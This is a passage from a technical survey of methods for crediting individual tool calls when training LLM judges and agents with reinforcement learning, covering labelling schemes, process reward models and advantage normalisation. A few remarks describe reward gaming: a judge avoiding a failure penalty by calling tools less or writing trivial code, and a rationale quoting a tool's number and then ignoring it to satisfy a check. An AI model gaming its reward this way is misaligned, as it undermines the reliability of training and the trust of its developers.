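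People can label calls well, but reinforcement learning produces too many to label by hand. Xu and colleagues trained TIR-Judge on 26,000 examples with eight runs per prompt, so even one call per run would produce 208,000 calls in a single pass through the data. People therefore label or check small samples, and rules or models label the rest. A rule can test whether code ran, whether a search repeats an earlier one word for word, or whether the judge picked the expected tool. OpenReward, a tool-calling reward model, includes a score for tool selection in its training reward. A rule will usually miss that two differently worded searches are for the same fact. A stronger model can detect this, though its judgments of which calls are worthwhile may differ from people's. A reference list of needed evidence narrows the model's task to deciding whether a call looked for or returned a listed fact.

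### Labels given before and after the output

A labeller who has seen a call's output may credit or blame the call for luck. To label the decision, the labeller should see only the information the judge had when it made the call.

*PRIOR* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the two kinds of label apart when assessing agents that answer questions about images. The agents could zoom in on part of an image or run Python code. A language model, GPT-6.1-Sol, answered three questions about a sample of the agents' runs.

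| Question | What the labeller sees |
|---|---|
| Was there a reason to use a tool? (first call only) | the question and the run up to the first call |
| Do the tool and its arguments suit the next step? | the run up to the call, and the call itself |
| Did the agent use the result correctly? | the result of a successful code call and what the agent wrote next |

For the first two questions, the labeller did not see the call's output, any later turns, the reference answer or which agent made the call. It saw the outputs of earlier calls, so it could still recognise a repeated search.

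The three labels can rank agents differently. Hu and colleagues compared an agent fine-tuned on a full set of demonstrations containing many calls with one fine-tuned only on the demonstrations with the most reasoning before each call. After reinforcement learning, on the mathematics benchmark MathVista, the agent trained on the full set had a good reason for its first call more often (62.5% of runs vs. 46.9%). But it less often chose a suitable tool and arguments (21.5% of calls vs. 35.5%) or used code results correctly (41.9% vs. 71.3%). A single label per call would have hidden this difference. The samples seem to have been small, since 62.5% and 46.9% match 20 and 15 runs out of 32, and the two agents' runs could come from different questions.

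Hu and colleagues used these labels to assess finished agents, not for training. The same protocol could supply a training reward for a judge, but withholding the reference verdict from labellers would then be especially important. A labeller who knows that A is correct because of the birth year can see that the word count was irrelevant, but the judge couldn't know that until it had counted.

Labels on calls also don't cover the calls that a judge should have made but didn't. Hu and colleagues note that their rates don't measure how often an agent answered directly when a tool would have helped. A labeller would have had nothing to mark in the AgentV-RL samples without calls.

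### A classifier trained on a stronger model's labels

In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small process reward model, the Tool-call Reward Model (TRM), to score the tool calls of question-answering agents. TRM does not call tools itself.

To make the training data, Ma and colleagues had a large model, DeepSeek-R1, answer questions with a search tool. They then gave each complete run back to DeepSeek-R1 and asked it to mark every call twice. The necessity mark $s^{ne}$ is 1 if the call was needed to make progress, and 0 if the information was already available or didn't help to answer the question. The quality mark $s^{q}$ is 1 only if the query was clear and precise. A slightly ambiguous query gets 0 even if it would probably still return something useful. The label for call $i$ is the product,

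$$s_i = s_i^{ne}\cdot s_i^{q}$$

so a call must pass both tests. An unnecessary but well-written search and a necessary but vague one therefore get the same label of 0, although the first calls for fewer searches and the second for better wording. Both marks seem to be needed. When Ma and colleagues trained agents with the quality mark alone, the agents called tools too often and did worst, while the necessity mark alone reduced the number of calls but gave weaker results than the product.

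DeepSeek-R1 saw the tool outputs and everything that followed, so its labels reflect both the decision to make a call and the result. Its instructions were to judge whether the call was needed and how the query was worded, which should limit the effect of luck, but it may still mark a search down for finding nothing. DeepSeek-R1 had also made the calls it was labelling.

The classifier itself is a language model from the Qwen2.5 family with its output layer replaced by a single linear layer. It reads the run up to the last token of a call's output and produces a probability $\tilde s_i$ that the call is good. Training minimises the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, averaged over the $n$ calls in a run:

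$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_i\log\tilde s_i+(1-s_i)\log(1-\tilde s_i)\big)\Big]$$

The classifier reads the output of the call it scores but nothing after it, so it can't copy a label that depends on later events. At best it can predict how such calls usually turn out, which removes some of the labeller's hindsight.

Ma and colleagues tested classifiers of different sizes by having each choose among $n$ runs per question from Search-R1, an agent trained to search. The classifier picked the run with the highest product of scores. The questions were new ones from HotpotQA, one of the two sources of training questions, and others from a different benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA. With 10,000 labelled runs, classifiers of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did best. The 7-billion-parameter version did worse, perhaps because it overfitted the small dataset. Ma and colleagues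 found 10,000 runs sufficient for stable results with the 3B model, and they used 20,000 for a separate classifier that scores Python calls in mathematics problems. The TRM's choices beat a majority vote among the runs but fell short of a perfect selector, which would pick a correct answer whenever any run contained one.

These tests are weak evidence of the quality of the call scores, because the product also includes the classifier's estimate that the final answer is correct. That estimate alone might beat a majority vote. Multiplying the scores also favours runs with few calls. Suppose the three calls on the biographies score 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8, and the correct verdict scores 0.85. The product is about 0.06. A run with one search scored 0.9 and a wrong verdict scored 0.1 gets 0.09, so the selector would choose the wrong verdict because of a redundant search in the other run.

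TRM's scores were more clearly useful in reinforcement learning, where adding them raised agents' average accuracy by one to two points over outcome-only reward. To use the same method for a judge, a developer would have to redefine a necessary call as one that helps to decide between the responses. The labeller would then have to read the responses and the user's instructions as well as the run.

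### TaTToo, a process reward model that uses tools

In *TaTToo*, Zou, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that calls tools itself, so their results are directly relevant to training judges. TaTToo checks solutions to questions about tables. It reads a solution step by step, writes a rationale for each step, and marks it correct or incorrect. While checking, it can run Python or SQL code, or look up particular cells.

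Zou and colleagues built it after finding that an existing process reward model's scores depended little on the table. They took 500 steps in which a model had picked out part of a table to answer a question, and made a second version of each step with that part replaced by a random part of the same table. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a text-only process reward model with 72 billion parameters, gave the two versions nearly identical distributions of scores. Such a scorer would be useless for labelling table queries, since it would label a query as good whatever the query returned. Random replacement is an easy test that developers could run on any labeller of calls before they train on its labels.

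Errors in using the table were also common among the solutions the same model preferred. Human experts examined 500 wrong answers that the model had picked as the best of 32. They traced 47.7% to selecting the wrong part of the table, 34.3% to misusing the right part, and 12.0% to reasoning that didn't involve the table. Putting the relevant part of the table directly before a step improved the reward model's choices.

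TaTToo learned from about 60,000 examples with a label for every step. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.1 supplied solutions, and people and models together removed the poor ones. Language models then judged whether each step was correct and explained why. Where a solution had picked the wrong part of the table, people supplied the right one before the later steps were judged. Zou and colleagues then went through the explanations and replaced every mental calculation or table lookup with a tool call and its result. TaTToo first imitated these examples and then trained with a version of GRPO, using this signal for each step $i$:

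$$s_i=\mathbb{I}[\hat r_i=r_i]+\lambda_{\text{cal}}\log p_\theta(r_i)+\lambda_{\text{tool}}\,\text{support}(\hat v_i)$$

The first term is 1 if TaTToo's verdict $\hat r_i$ matches the label $r_i$. The second is a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label falls, which discourages confident mistakes. The third depends on support, which is 1 if the rationale $\hat v_i$ correctly incorporates tool outputs and 0 otherwise.

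On most tasks, $\lambda_{\text{cal}}=0.8$ and $\lambda_{\text{tool}}=1.0$ gave the best results, so supported tool use adds as much reward as a correct verdict. If TaTToo gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 and marks the step correctly, the reward is 1.92 with supported tool use and 0.92 without it. If TaTToo gives the correct label a probability of only 0.30 and marks the step incorrectly, the reward is 0.04 with supported tool use and −0.96 without it.

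Much depends on the third term, but Zou and colleagues define support without specifying whether a rule, a person or another model decides if the rationale has used the output correctly. A rationale could easily satisfy a rule that looks for the tool's number by quoting the number and then ignoring it. A model could check whether the conclusion follows from the output, but it would make errors of its own.

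Zou and colleagues tested each part of the signal by training TaTToo without it. For each question, a separate 14-billion-parameter model wrote 32 solutions and TaTToo picked one. The figures are accuracies on three types of questions from TableBench, a benchmark of table problems.

| Training | Numerical reasoning | Fact checking | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 73.7 | 75.2 | 26.4 |
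| GRPO with its original rule-based reward | 73.1 | 75.8 | 28.6 |
| Full signal without the tool term | 74.6 | 76.3 | 30.3 |
| Full signal without calibration | 76.2 | 80.5 | 33.2 |
| Full signal | 78.1 | 82.0 | 34.3 |

Removing the tool term lowered scores by 3.5 to 5.7 points, which is most of the gain from reinforcement learning on the first two tasks and half of it on the third. The 8-billion-parameter TaTToo beat the much larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored 75.3, 79.8 and 32.4, on all three tasks, but lost on all three without the tool term.

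Accuracy rose as the weight on the tool term increased to about 1.0. On fact checking, accuracy was 76.3% at a weight of 0.1, 76.9% at 0.5 and 82.0% at 1.0. Raising the weight to 1.3 slightly lowered accuracy on two tasks and slightly raised it on data analysis. The calibration weight had less effect, and accuracy on numerical reasoning stayed between 76.8% and 78.5%.

TaTToo also led on two other table benchmarks when choosing among 32 solutions. When it guided the search step by step, average accuracy across the five tasks rose from 45.0% to 54.8% as the number of candidates grew. With GenPRM, a 32-billion-parameter process reward model, accuracy levelled off at around 51%.

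This is good evidence that labelling tool use helps to train a tool-calling reward model, but weaker evidence for crediting single calls, because Zou and colleagues combine the signals for all steps into one reward per run before they compute the advantage. The improvement may also have come partly from more frequent tool use. They report that, in a sample of 500 runs, the share of checking that used tools rose by 26.3% after reinforcement learning. Comparing their method with a version that rewarded any successful call, whether or not the rationale used its output, would show how much the support label itself contributes.

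### Labels tied to needed evidence

Support shows that the judge used an output, but the output may contain nothing new. To catch redundant calls, a labeller can compare each call with a list of the evidence the task requires.

*Making Every Tool Call Count* (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a list for every training question. The agent answers questions about images and can crop the image, search by image or search by text. A stronger model reads the agent's early runs and extracts a necessary tool-evidence path, which is an ordered list of steps. Each step has a goal, the tool to use and the information the agent should get from the output. If the early runs failed, the stronger model fills in the missing steps.

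During training, another model labels each call twice. It checks whether the agent's stated intention and its call were aimed at a goal on the path, then whether the agent's next piece of reasoning contains the required information. Like the labels in PRIOR, these separate the decision from the use of the result, but here they feed into the reward. For a path with $N$ steps, the process reward is

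$$R_{\text{path}}=\frac{1}{N}\big[(1-\lambda_g)H_{\text{info}}+\lambda_g H_{\text{goal}}-\lambda_g M-\lambda_d D\big]$$

where $H_{\text{goal}}$ is the number of goals that the agent aimed at, $H_{\text{info}}$ the number of required facts it took from the outputs, $M$ the number of calls that matched no goal, and $D$ the number of extra calls aimed at a goal that an earlier call had already targeted. The weights $\lambda_g$ and $\lambda_d$ set the balance.

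For the biographies, the path might consist only of searching for the birth year. With both weights at 0.5, a run that makes only the first search earns the full 1.0. The reworded search subtracts 0.5 as a duplicate and the word count subtracts 0.5 as off-target, so a run with all three calls earns 0. If the path also includes checking the word limit, the word count fulfils a goal and the same run earns 0.75.

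A call is penalized as a duplicate if it looks for the same information as an earlier call, even if the earlier call found nothing. Suppose the first search for the year returns nothing and a second one succeeds. The second search earns 0.5 for the information and loses 0.5 as a duplicate, so the path reward is the same as if the agent had given up after the first. Lowering $\lambda_d$, or counting duplicates only after the agent has the fact, would leave some reward for trying again.

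Long and colleagues report that their 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 70.3% over seven image benchmarks, compared with 68.3% for SenseNova-MARS-8B, the best rival agent. Comparing finished agents can't separate the effect of the labels from other differences in training. Like Zou and colleagues, they add all the labels into one reward per run, so the first search for the birth year would share the penalty for the reworded search.

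*EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) credits each turn separately. It trains search agents on artificial questions built from chains of known facts, so the evidence needed for each question is already known. It splits this evidence into $K$ short claims that can be checked separately. After a run, a language model finds the earliest tool output that explicitly states each claim, ignoring anything the agent inferred. A turn earns $1/K$ for each claim it was first to find, so repeating a search earns nothing. In a human check of 67 claims, the model was right 91% of the time about whether a claim had support.

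A turn also gets credit for claims found later in the run, discounted by 5% for each turn in between. EG-GRPO then compares the turn's total credit with the totals of turns at which the agent had already found the same claims. If there are too few of these, it uses turns with the same number of claims, and if those are also too few, all turns on the question. It adds the resulting step advantage, with a weight of 0.5, to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole run.

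If the birth year is the only claim on the biographies, the first search earns 1 and the other two calls earn 0. When EG-GRPO compares those two calls with other turns where the year was already known, none of the turns can earn anything, so every step advantage in the group is zero and doesn't discourage the two calls. If the judge had counted the words before searching, the word count would have received 0.95, almost as much as the search itself, because the search came next.

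A 4-billion-parameter agent trained with EG-GRPO averaged 32.3% over five search benchmarks, compared with 27.3% for GRPO, and almost half of the total gain came from GAIA. A 30-billion-parameter agent averaged 34.3% with EG-GRPO and 30.6% with GRPO. Luo and colleagues also tested C-GRPO, which scores the evidence for a whole run instead of each turn. It averaged 28.6% with the smaller agent and 32.5% with the larger one. This suggests that locating the evidence within the run helps, although EG-GRPO and C-GRPO also define the evidence differently. During training, the smaller agent's number of tool calls fell sharply with GRPO and more gradually with EG-GRPO.

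Correct runs often find support for less than half of the supposedly required claims. Luo and colleagues sampled eight runs on each of 320 questions and measured the share of these claims that each run explicitly supported. The median was 42.0% for correct runs and 26.3% for wrong ones. The agents may have known some facts already, inferred them or taken another route. The labels give no credit for a useful call that isn't on the planned route, which may be one reason why doubling the weight of the step advantage to 1.0 lowered accuracy on GAIA from 45.9% to 37.2%.

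*Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025), which also trains a search agent, needs no list because it labels calls by novelty. A model classes each search as new or redundant, and each page visit as exploring something new, verifying an earlier finding or repeating earlier work. The separate class for verification is useful for a judge, whose checks often confirm a conclusion it has already reached. But a call can be new without being useful, such as a search for the favourite food of the person in the biographies.

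### What the labels would say about the biographies

The methods mostly give the same label to call 2, the reworded search, but different labels to call 3, the word count. The entries below apply each method's definition to the invented run.

| Label | Call 2, the reworded search | Call 3, the word count |
|---|---|---|
| PRIOR's label before the output | unjustified, because the page is already in the text | justified by the user's word limit |
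| TRM | 0, because it is unnecessary | 1 if the labeller counts the limit as part of the task |
| TaTToo's support | 1 if the rationale uses the page correctly | 1 if the rationale uses the count correctly |
| Necessary tool-evidence path | duplicate, with a penalty | off-target, unless the path includes the limit |
| EG-GRPO's claims | no new evidence | no new evidence, unless the limit is a claim |
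| Fathom-DeepResearch's novelty classes | redundant | no class for word counts, but not a repeat |

Support is the only label that misses the reworded search, because it records whether the judge used the output, not whether the judge needed it. The word count is harder to label because a judge has to check requirements that both responses may meet. A question-answering agent can stop once it has the facts behind the answer, so a list of those facts covers most of its work. A judge's list should cover everything that could have decided the comparison.

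A developer could build such lists for artificial pairs by copying a good response and planting one error, such as a wrong birth year. The two responses would then differ in one known fact. But if the list contained only that fact, the labels would penalise the word-count call whenever the error lay elsewhere, and the judge would learn to look for the kinds of error that developers tend to plant. Adding each of the user's explicit requirements to the list would stop the labels from penalising the word-count call, and the reworded search would still count as a duplicate.

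## How call-level credit enters the training update

Training changes the model through the advantage on each token. If a developer scores each call separately but adds the scores into one reward per run before computing the advantage, every token in that run gets the same advantage, and the calls don't receive separate credit. TaTToo combines its scores this way.

### The same labels, summed or kept apart

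Suppose a judge makes two runs on the biographies, with two calls in each, and a labeller marks each call 1 for good or 0 for bad.

| | Call 1 | Call 2 | Verdict | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 (search for the birth year) | 0 (the same search again) | 1 (right) | 2 |
| Run 2 | 0 (a vague search) | 1 (search for the birth year) | 0 (wrong) | 1 |

The sums have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO gives every token in run 1 an advantage of +1 and every token in run 2 an advantage of −1. This reinforces the repeated search in run 1 and discourages the good search in run 2, just as using the verdicts without the four labels would have done. Normalising each column separately gives +1, −1 and +1 for run 1 and the opposite for run 2, so both good calls get +1 and both bad calls get −1.

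Summed labels are more useful in larger groups, where runs with the same verdict can differ in their call scores. Good calls appear more often in runs with high totals, so training reinforces them on average. This may be how the tool term helped TaTToo. But the credit for each call also includes noise from the run's other calls.

With a single reward for the whole run, a good tool call can also earn the same zero as a bad one when the run fails for an unrelated reason. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two coding models, gives an example. Without explicit training on instruction following, over half of the agentic tasks earned zero reward because the model broke a rule in its system message, before the evaluation reached its code.

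### A score at the end of each call

Ma and colleagues keep the scores apart when they train agents with TRM, their classifier of tool calls. They place each call's score on the last token of that call and the outcome reward on the last token of the answer. For GRPO, they normalise the scores of all first calls in a group together, then those of all second calls, and so on. If $\hat s_{g,i}$ is the normalised score of call $i$ in run $g$, and $\hat R_g$ is the normalised outcome, the advantage of token $j$ is

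$$A_{g,j}=\hat R_g+\alpha\sum_{i:\,e_i\ge j}\gamma^{\,e_i-j}\,\hat s_{g,i}$$

where $e_i$ is the position of the last token of call $i$, counting only tokens that the model wrote. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.01 for GRPO, and $\gamma$ discounts scores that arrive later. The outcome reaches every token at full strength.

With such a small $\alpha$, the outcome still dominates any single run. In the two-run example without discounting, the good search in run 2 gets −0.99 instead of −1.00. The good search in run 1 gets exactly +1.00, because the −0.01 for the repeat after it cancels its own +0.01. The scores have more influence over many runs, because the outcome's effect on a redundant search averages out to almost nothing, while a score of −0.01 lowers its credit every time. The scores are also the only signal when every run in a group gets the same outcome.

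For PPO, Ma and colleagues add the raw scores with a weight of 0.05. The figures below are average accuracies on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Agent and algorithm | Outcome only | With TRM's call scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 32.75 | 34.93 |
| 3B, GRPO | 42.33 | 43.49 |
| 7B, PPO | 37.94 | 39.95 |
| 7B, GRPO | 46.90 | 48.62 |

Agents that solved mathematics problems with Python gained 1.5 to 2.2 points. In a test with many different tools, including ones for library management and travel booking, a 7B agent's F1 score rose from 39.7 to 43.3. Scoring the calls slowed each training step by about 9%.

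The choice of weight matters as much as the scores. With PPO and the 3B agent, weights of 0.01 and 0.3 gave averages of 32.17 and 30.56, both below outcome-only training. With GRPO, a weight of 0.1 gave 42.40, almost no gain. Ma and colleagues compared the weights on the same seven benchmarks as in their main results, so the reported gains are probably somewhat overstated.

In one test, the 3B agent was trained using PPO, with TRM's call scores combined into one score for each of the agent's runs. Average accuracy was 33.58, compared with 32.75 for outcomes alone and 34.93 for scores placed at each call. Placing the scores at each call therefore accounted for more than half of the gain over outcomes alone, though each figure seems to come from a single training run.

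### Why one average for all calls led to fewer calls

Ma and colleagues also tried group-level normalisation, which pools every call score in a group and subtracts a single mean. The agents learned to make fewer calls, averaging 2.36 per question compared with 2.72 under turn-level normalisation. Ma and colleagues attribute this to errors building up over a run, so that later calls tend to score lower.

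A hypothetical group of four runs shows how this discourages calls. Two runs stop after one call, and the other two make three each. Every first call scores 0.9, every second call 0.6 and every third call 0.3. The eight scores have a mean of 0.675 and a standard deviation of about 0.25.

| Call | Score | Normalised over the group | Normalised by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | +0.90 | 0 |
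| Second | 0.6 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Third | 0.3 | −1.51 | 0 |

A third call gets −1.51 here even though it is exactly as good as the other third call. Later scores also count towards earlier tokens, so the tokens that begin the second call get −0.30 − 1.51 = −1.81, without discounting and before multiplying by $\alpha$. A run that answers instead of making the second call avoids this penalty. The first search has a score of 0.9 in both short and long runs, but it gets +0.90 in a short run and −0.90 in a long one. Repeated updates of this kind train the model to stop early.

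Turn-level normalisation removes that pressure because it compares third calls only with other third calls. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, it raised GRPO's average accuracy from 41.18 to 42.47. Neither figure matches their main GRPO results, so this test may have used a different set-up. Still, the gain suggests that some of the lost calls were useful.

Normalising scores by call position can also remove a useful penalty, as EG-GRPO's comparisons can. If the third call is a redundant search in every run, TRM gives all the third calls a low score, and subtracting their mean leaves them with zero. Group-level normalisation would have penalised them. Subtracting a small fixed amount per call after normalisation would restore some of that penalty.

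### When only one run reaches the third call

The comparisons also become less reliable as fewer runs remain. If only one run in a group makes a third call, the mean for that turn is the call's own score and the standard deviation is zero, so TRM's formula divides zero by zero. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which would make the advantage zero however good or bad the call was.

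Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SLCA-GRPO*, set the advantage to zero when fewer than two runs contain the part they are scoring. They warn against substituting a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because the raw score would then become the advantage. A poor call with a score of 0.2 would get an advantage of +0.2, and training would reinforce it.

With only two runs, normalisation can exaggerate tiny differences, as it can in A²TGPO. If the third call scores 0.51 in one run and 0.50 in the other, the normalised scores are +1 and −1, the same as they would be for 0.95 and 0.05.

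These cases would be common for a judge that makes few calls. If each run has a 15% chance of reaching a third call, about a third of third calls will be the only one in their group of eight runs. A developer could compare such calls with a wider set, as EG-GRPO does, or use PPO, which relies on a critic instead of comparing runs.

Calls at the same turn may also serve different purposes. One run may search for the birth year first and count the words second, while another does the reverse. Turn-level normalisation then compares a search with a word count, so a judge could get less credit for a sound check because another run happened to begin with a better one. Grouping calls by purpose would be fairer but would split the group into even smaller sets.

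### Separate advantages for calls and answers

Zhan and colleagues divide each run into only two parts. The tool segment contains everything the agent writes up to its last call, including the reasoning between calls. The summary segment is the reply it writes after the last tool output. Each has its own reward, and the advantage of token $t$ in run $i$ depends on which segment it belongs to:

$$\hat A_{i,t}=\begin{cases}\lambda_{\text{tool}}\,\dfrac{R_i^{\text{tool}}-\mu^{\text{tool}}}{\sigma^{\text{tool}}} & \text{in the tool segment}\\[2ex] \lambda_{\text{sum}}\,\dfrac{R_i^{\text{sum}}-\mu^{\text{sum}}}{\sigma^{\text{sum}}} & \text{in the summary segment}\end{cases}$$

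Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each reward within the group. The weights $\lambda$ have to come after normalisation because multiplying every reward by a constant beforehand also scales the mean and standard deviation, so the constant cancels out.

In one of Zhan and colleagues' examples, a customer asks whether an order can be refunded to the original payment method. The agent correctly looks up the order and the refund policy, which allows only store credit for opened items, but then wrongly answers yes. If the whole run shares a single advantage, the wrong answer can outweigh the good reward for the tool calls and discourage both lookups, whereas separate advantages penalise only the reply.

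The tool reward is based on comparing the agent's calls with a set of reference calls, checking their format, tool names and arguments, and the number of calls in the first step. A language model grades the reply. Zhan and colleagues trained agents with simulated tools and ran each main comparison three times. On their own test set, a 7B agent succeeded on 79.13% of tasks when each reward had its own advantage and 76.60% when a single advantage was based on the summed rewards. A task counted as a success if the tool reward was at least 0.9, so the test measures almost the same thing as the training signal.

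The difference was larger on τ²-Bench, an independent test of customer-service agents, at 41.0% compared with 31.9%. Replacing the single advantage changes both the normalisation and which tokens receive each reward. The second change seems to matter, since Zhan and colleagues put the effect of keeping the reply's reward away from the tool tokens at 5.51 points on τ²-Bench.

This method doesn't distinguish between calls in the same run. If the tool reward in the two-run example were the average call score, both runs would get 0.5, and all four calls would have an advantage of zero. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest combining their method with one that credits individual steps, but they haven't tested this.

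TRM adds the full final outcome to every call, while SLCA-GRPO removes it from the tool tokens entirely. Removing it may be a good way to reduce noise for an agent with reliable reference calls. For a judge, however, verdict accuracy would then not directly influence which checks the judge made. If the labels overlooked a useful kind of check, correct verdicts could not make up for the omission.

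A run without calls has no tool tokens to penalise, so Zhan and colleagues apply a reward of −0.5 to the reply when a task requires a tool and the agent doesn't use one. They tested this by setting the summary advantage to zero, with and without an exception for these runs. At the end of training, 0.5% of runs omitted a required call with the exception, compared with 14.2% without it. Removing the exception also reduced success on their test set from 78.7% to 67.5%. A judge would need a similar penalty, because it can also go wrong by making no calls, as AgentV-RL's verifier did.

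### When calls receive negative credit overall

Ordinary GRPO can also give tool calls more negative than positive credit when most runs end correctly. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* studies a multi-turn version that counts a run's reward once for each turn before computing the mean and standard deviation. Suppose six runs in a group of eight end correctly, each call is 40 tokens long, and every run ends with a turn for the answer.

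| | Six correct runs | Two wrong runs |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per run | 2 | 4 |
| Calls per run | 1 | 3 |
| Tool-call tokens per turn | 20 | 30 |
| Advantage of every token | +0.82 | −1.22 |

The correct runs contain 240 tool-call tokens in total, and so do the wrong ones, but the negative advantage is larger. The advantages on tool-call tokens therefore add up to about −98. In general, the total is

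$$\sum_i m_iA_i=M\sigma\,(\bar m^{+}-\bar m^{-})$$

where $m_i$ is the number of tool-call tokens in run $i$, $M$ the number of turns in the group, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards counted by turn, and $\bar m^{+}$ and $\bar m^{-}$ the average number of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and wrong runs. The total is negative whenever wrong runs contain more tool-call tokens per turn.

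Long runs make the imbalance worse when the algorithm averages over tokens. If the correct runs above have 200 tokens each and the wrong ones 500, the average tool credit per token is +0.049 when every run has equal weight and −0.045 when every token does. In the paper's training data, length weighting turned positive tool credit negative in 73.6% of batches. Failed calls contribute too, because agents often retry after an error, and each retry in a wrong run adds tokens with negative advantages.

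Even when the total is negative, training may not discourage calling on average. After a failed call, an agent is more likely to end up wrong whether it retries or gives up, so both choices can have negative advantages. The difference between them determines what the agent learns. But lowering the probability of the calls it wrote also moves probability to text it didn't write, which may include malformed calls. That would fit the paper's observations of a 3B agent trained on mathematics with Python, in which the share of calls that ran successfully fell during training while the rate of tool use stayed roughly stable.

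The proposed method, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), makes three changes. First, if the mean advantage of all tool-call tokens on a prompt is negative, TACA adds enough to each token's advantage to bring the mean to zero. In the example, the mean is −98/480 = −0.20, so tool-call tokens in correct runs rise from +0.82 to +1.02 and those in wrong runs from −1.22 to −1.02. Because all calls get the same correction, the gap between correct and wrong runs does not change, and a good search in a wrong run still gets a substantial penalty.

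The second change credits the decision to call. It compares the average reward of runs that used tools, $\bar R_T$, with that of runs that answered directly, $\bar R_N$:

$$U=\frac{n}{n+\eta}\,(\bar R_T-\bar R_N)$$

Here $n$ is the size of the smaller set, and $\eta$ reduces the credit when that set has few runs. If four of five runs with tools are right, compared with one of three without, and $\eta=3$, then $U$ is about 0.23. TACA multiplies $U$ by a chosen weight, then adds the result to the tokens that open a tool call and subtracts it from those that open a direct answer. Runs without calls can therefore receive credit or blame for not calling a tool, but there is no comparison if every run in a group makes the same choice. The third change trains the agent to reproduce calls from earlier correct runs.

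A 1.5B agent averaged 33.24% on six mathematics benchmarks with TACA and 28.63% with multi-turn GRPO. Removing the correction to the mean reduced TACA's average by 2.97 points, and removing the credit for decisions reduced it by 2.66. TACA also improved the average accuracy of the three other agents tested by 1.6 to 3.6 points.

### A starting point for reward models

Of these ways to use call scores, TaTToo tested the single reward per run on a reward model. TRM, SLCA-GRPO and TACA all trained agents, so we can only infer that their gains would carry over to reward models.

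A developer could start by subtracting a fixed amount from the advantage of every token in a call that fails to run. This is simpler because it needs no labels or comparison between calls. In the group of eight judge runs where six are right, a failed call has an advantage of +0.58 in a correct run and −1.73 in a wrong one. With a penalty of 0.3, these become +0.28 and −2.03. If the failure had no effect on the verdict, the call's average credit falls from zero to −0.3, while the other calls keep the credit they had. TIR-Judge's reward penalizes good calls too, because one failed call lowers the reward for the whole run.

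This penalty would not apply to the reworded search, because that call runs without error. It also never rewards a call, so a judge could avoid the penalty by calling less often or by writing only trivial code. Adding TACA's credit for the decision to call would counteract this on prompts where runs with tools reach the right verdict more often than runs without them.

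## How noisy and how biased the estimates are

A call's score can be wrong because of sampling error or bias. Sampling error comes from drawing a limited number of runs or verdicts, so the developer can reduce it by drawing more. Drawing more doesn't reduce bias, which arises because the method measures something slightly different from the credit it should give. Training can tolerate a lot of sampling error because it averages over thousands of calls, but a bias pushes every update in the same wrong direction.

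### How many continuations ablation credit needs

Ablation credit, the drop in verdict accuracy without a call's output, compares two success rates. Suppose a developer samples the rest of the run $n$ times with the output and $n$ times without it. If accuracy is close to $p$ in both arms, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 16 continuations per arm and an accuracy of 0.7, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 0.16, more than three times an effect of 0.05. The developer would need about 670 continuations per arm for that effect to equal two standard errors. Even then, the estimate would fall short of two standard errors half the time, and detecting the effect 80% of the time would take about 1,300 per arm. The number needed falls with the square of the effect, so large effects take far fewer continuations to detect. To reach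 two standard errors, a search that raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.85 needs 13 continuations per arm, while the reworded search, which raises it from 0.85 to 0.86, needs about 9,900.

In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) measured this kind of noise in an agent that does household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. At 172 points in the agent's runs, Zhang compared the action it took with four alternatives, using 16 continuations for each. The credit was the success rate after the original action minus the average for the alternatives. Only 3 of the 172 credits had an uncertainty interval that excluded zero, and the median interval was 0.589 wide.

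Zhang then repeated the whole measurement with new random seeds. With 16 continuations per action, the Pearson correlation between the two sets of credits was 0.736, but the rank correlation was only 0.330. A few actions with large effects probably account for most of the Pearson correlation, while the order of the many small effects was largely chance. Within single runs, 103 of 150 untied pairs of actions had the same order in both sets. So 16 continuations may be enough to find the few calls that mattered a lot, but not to rank the rest.

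A judge's credits would probably be noisier than the ALFWorld credits, which differed between the two sets by only 0.056 on average. That small difference suggests that most ALFWorld success rates were close to 0 or 1, where sampling error is small. A judge that is guessing between two responses has a success rate of 0.5, where sampling error is largest.

Training doesn't require a reliable score for every call, but the scores should at least be less noisy than the outcome they refine. At an accuracy of 0.7, the reward for one run has a standard deviation of 0.46. Ablation credit has a standard deviation of 0.65 with one continuation per arm, 0.46 with two and 0.32 with four. It therefore needs at least three continuations per arm to be less noisy than the outcome, and the same computation could be used for more ordinary runs instead.

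The extra computation can still shorten training overall. *VinePPO* (2024) estimated the value of each reasoning step by continuing the solution from that point several times, in models that solve mathematics problems without tools. Accuracy rose as the number of continuations increased from one to three to nine. With nine, each training step took up to twice as long as in PPO for a 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. But training reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took for the larger model and one third for the smaller.

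### One verdict before the call and one after

It takes little compute to force one verdict from the judge before a call and one after, but the resulting estimate is noisy. If the call is useless and the judge is guessing, each verdict is a coin flip. If the two verdicts are also independent, the call gets +1 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight runs with three useless calls each, about six of the 24 calls would get +1 and about six would get −1.

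Correlation between the two verdicts makes these false scores rarer. If each verdict is right with probability $p$ and their correlation is $\rho$, then for a useless call

$$P(+1)=P(-1)=p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

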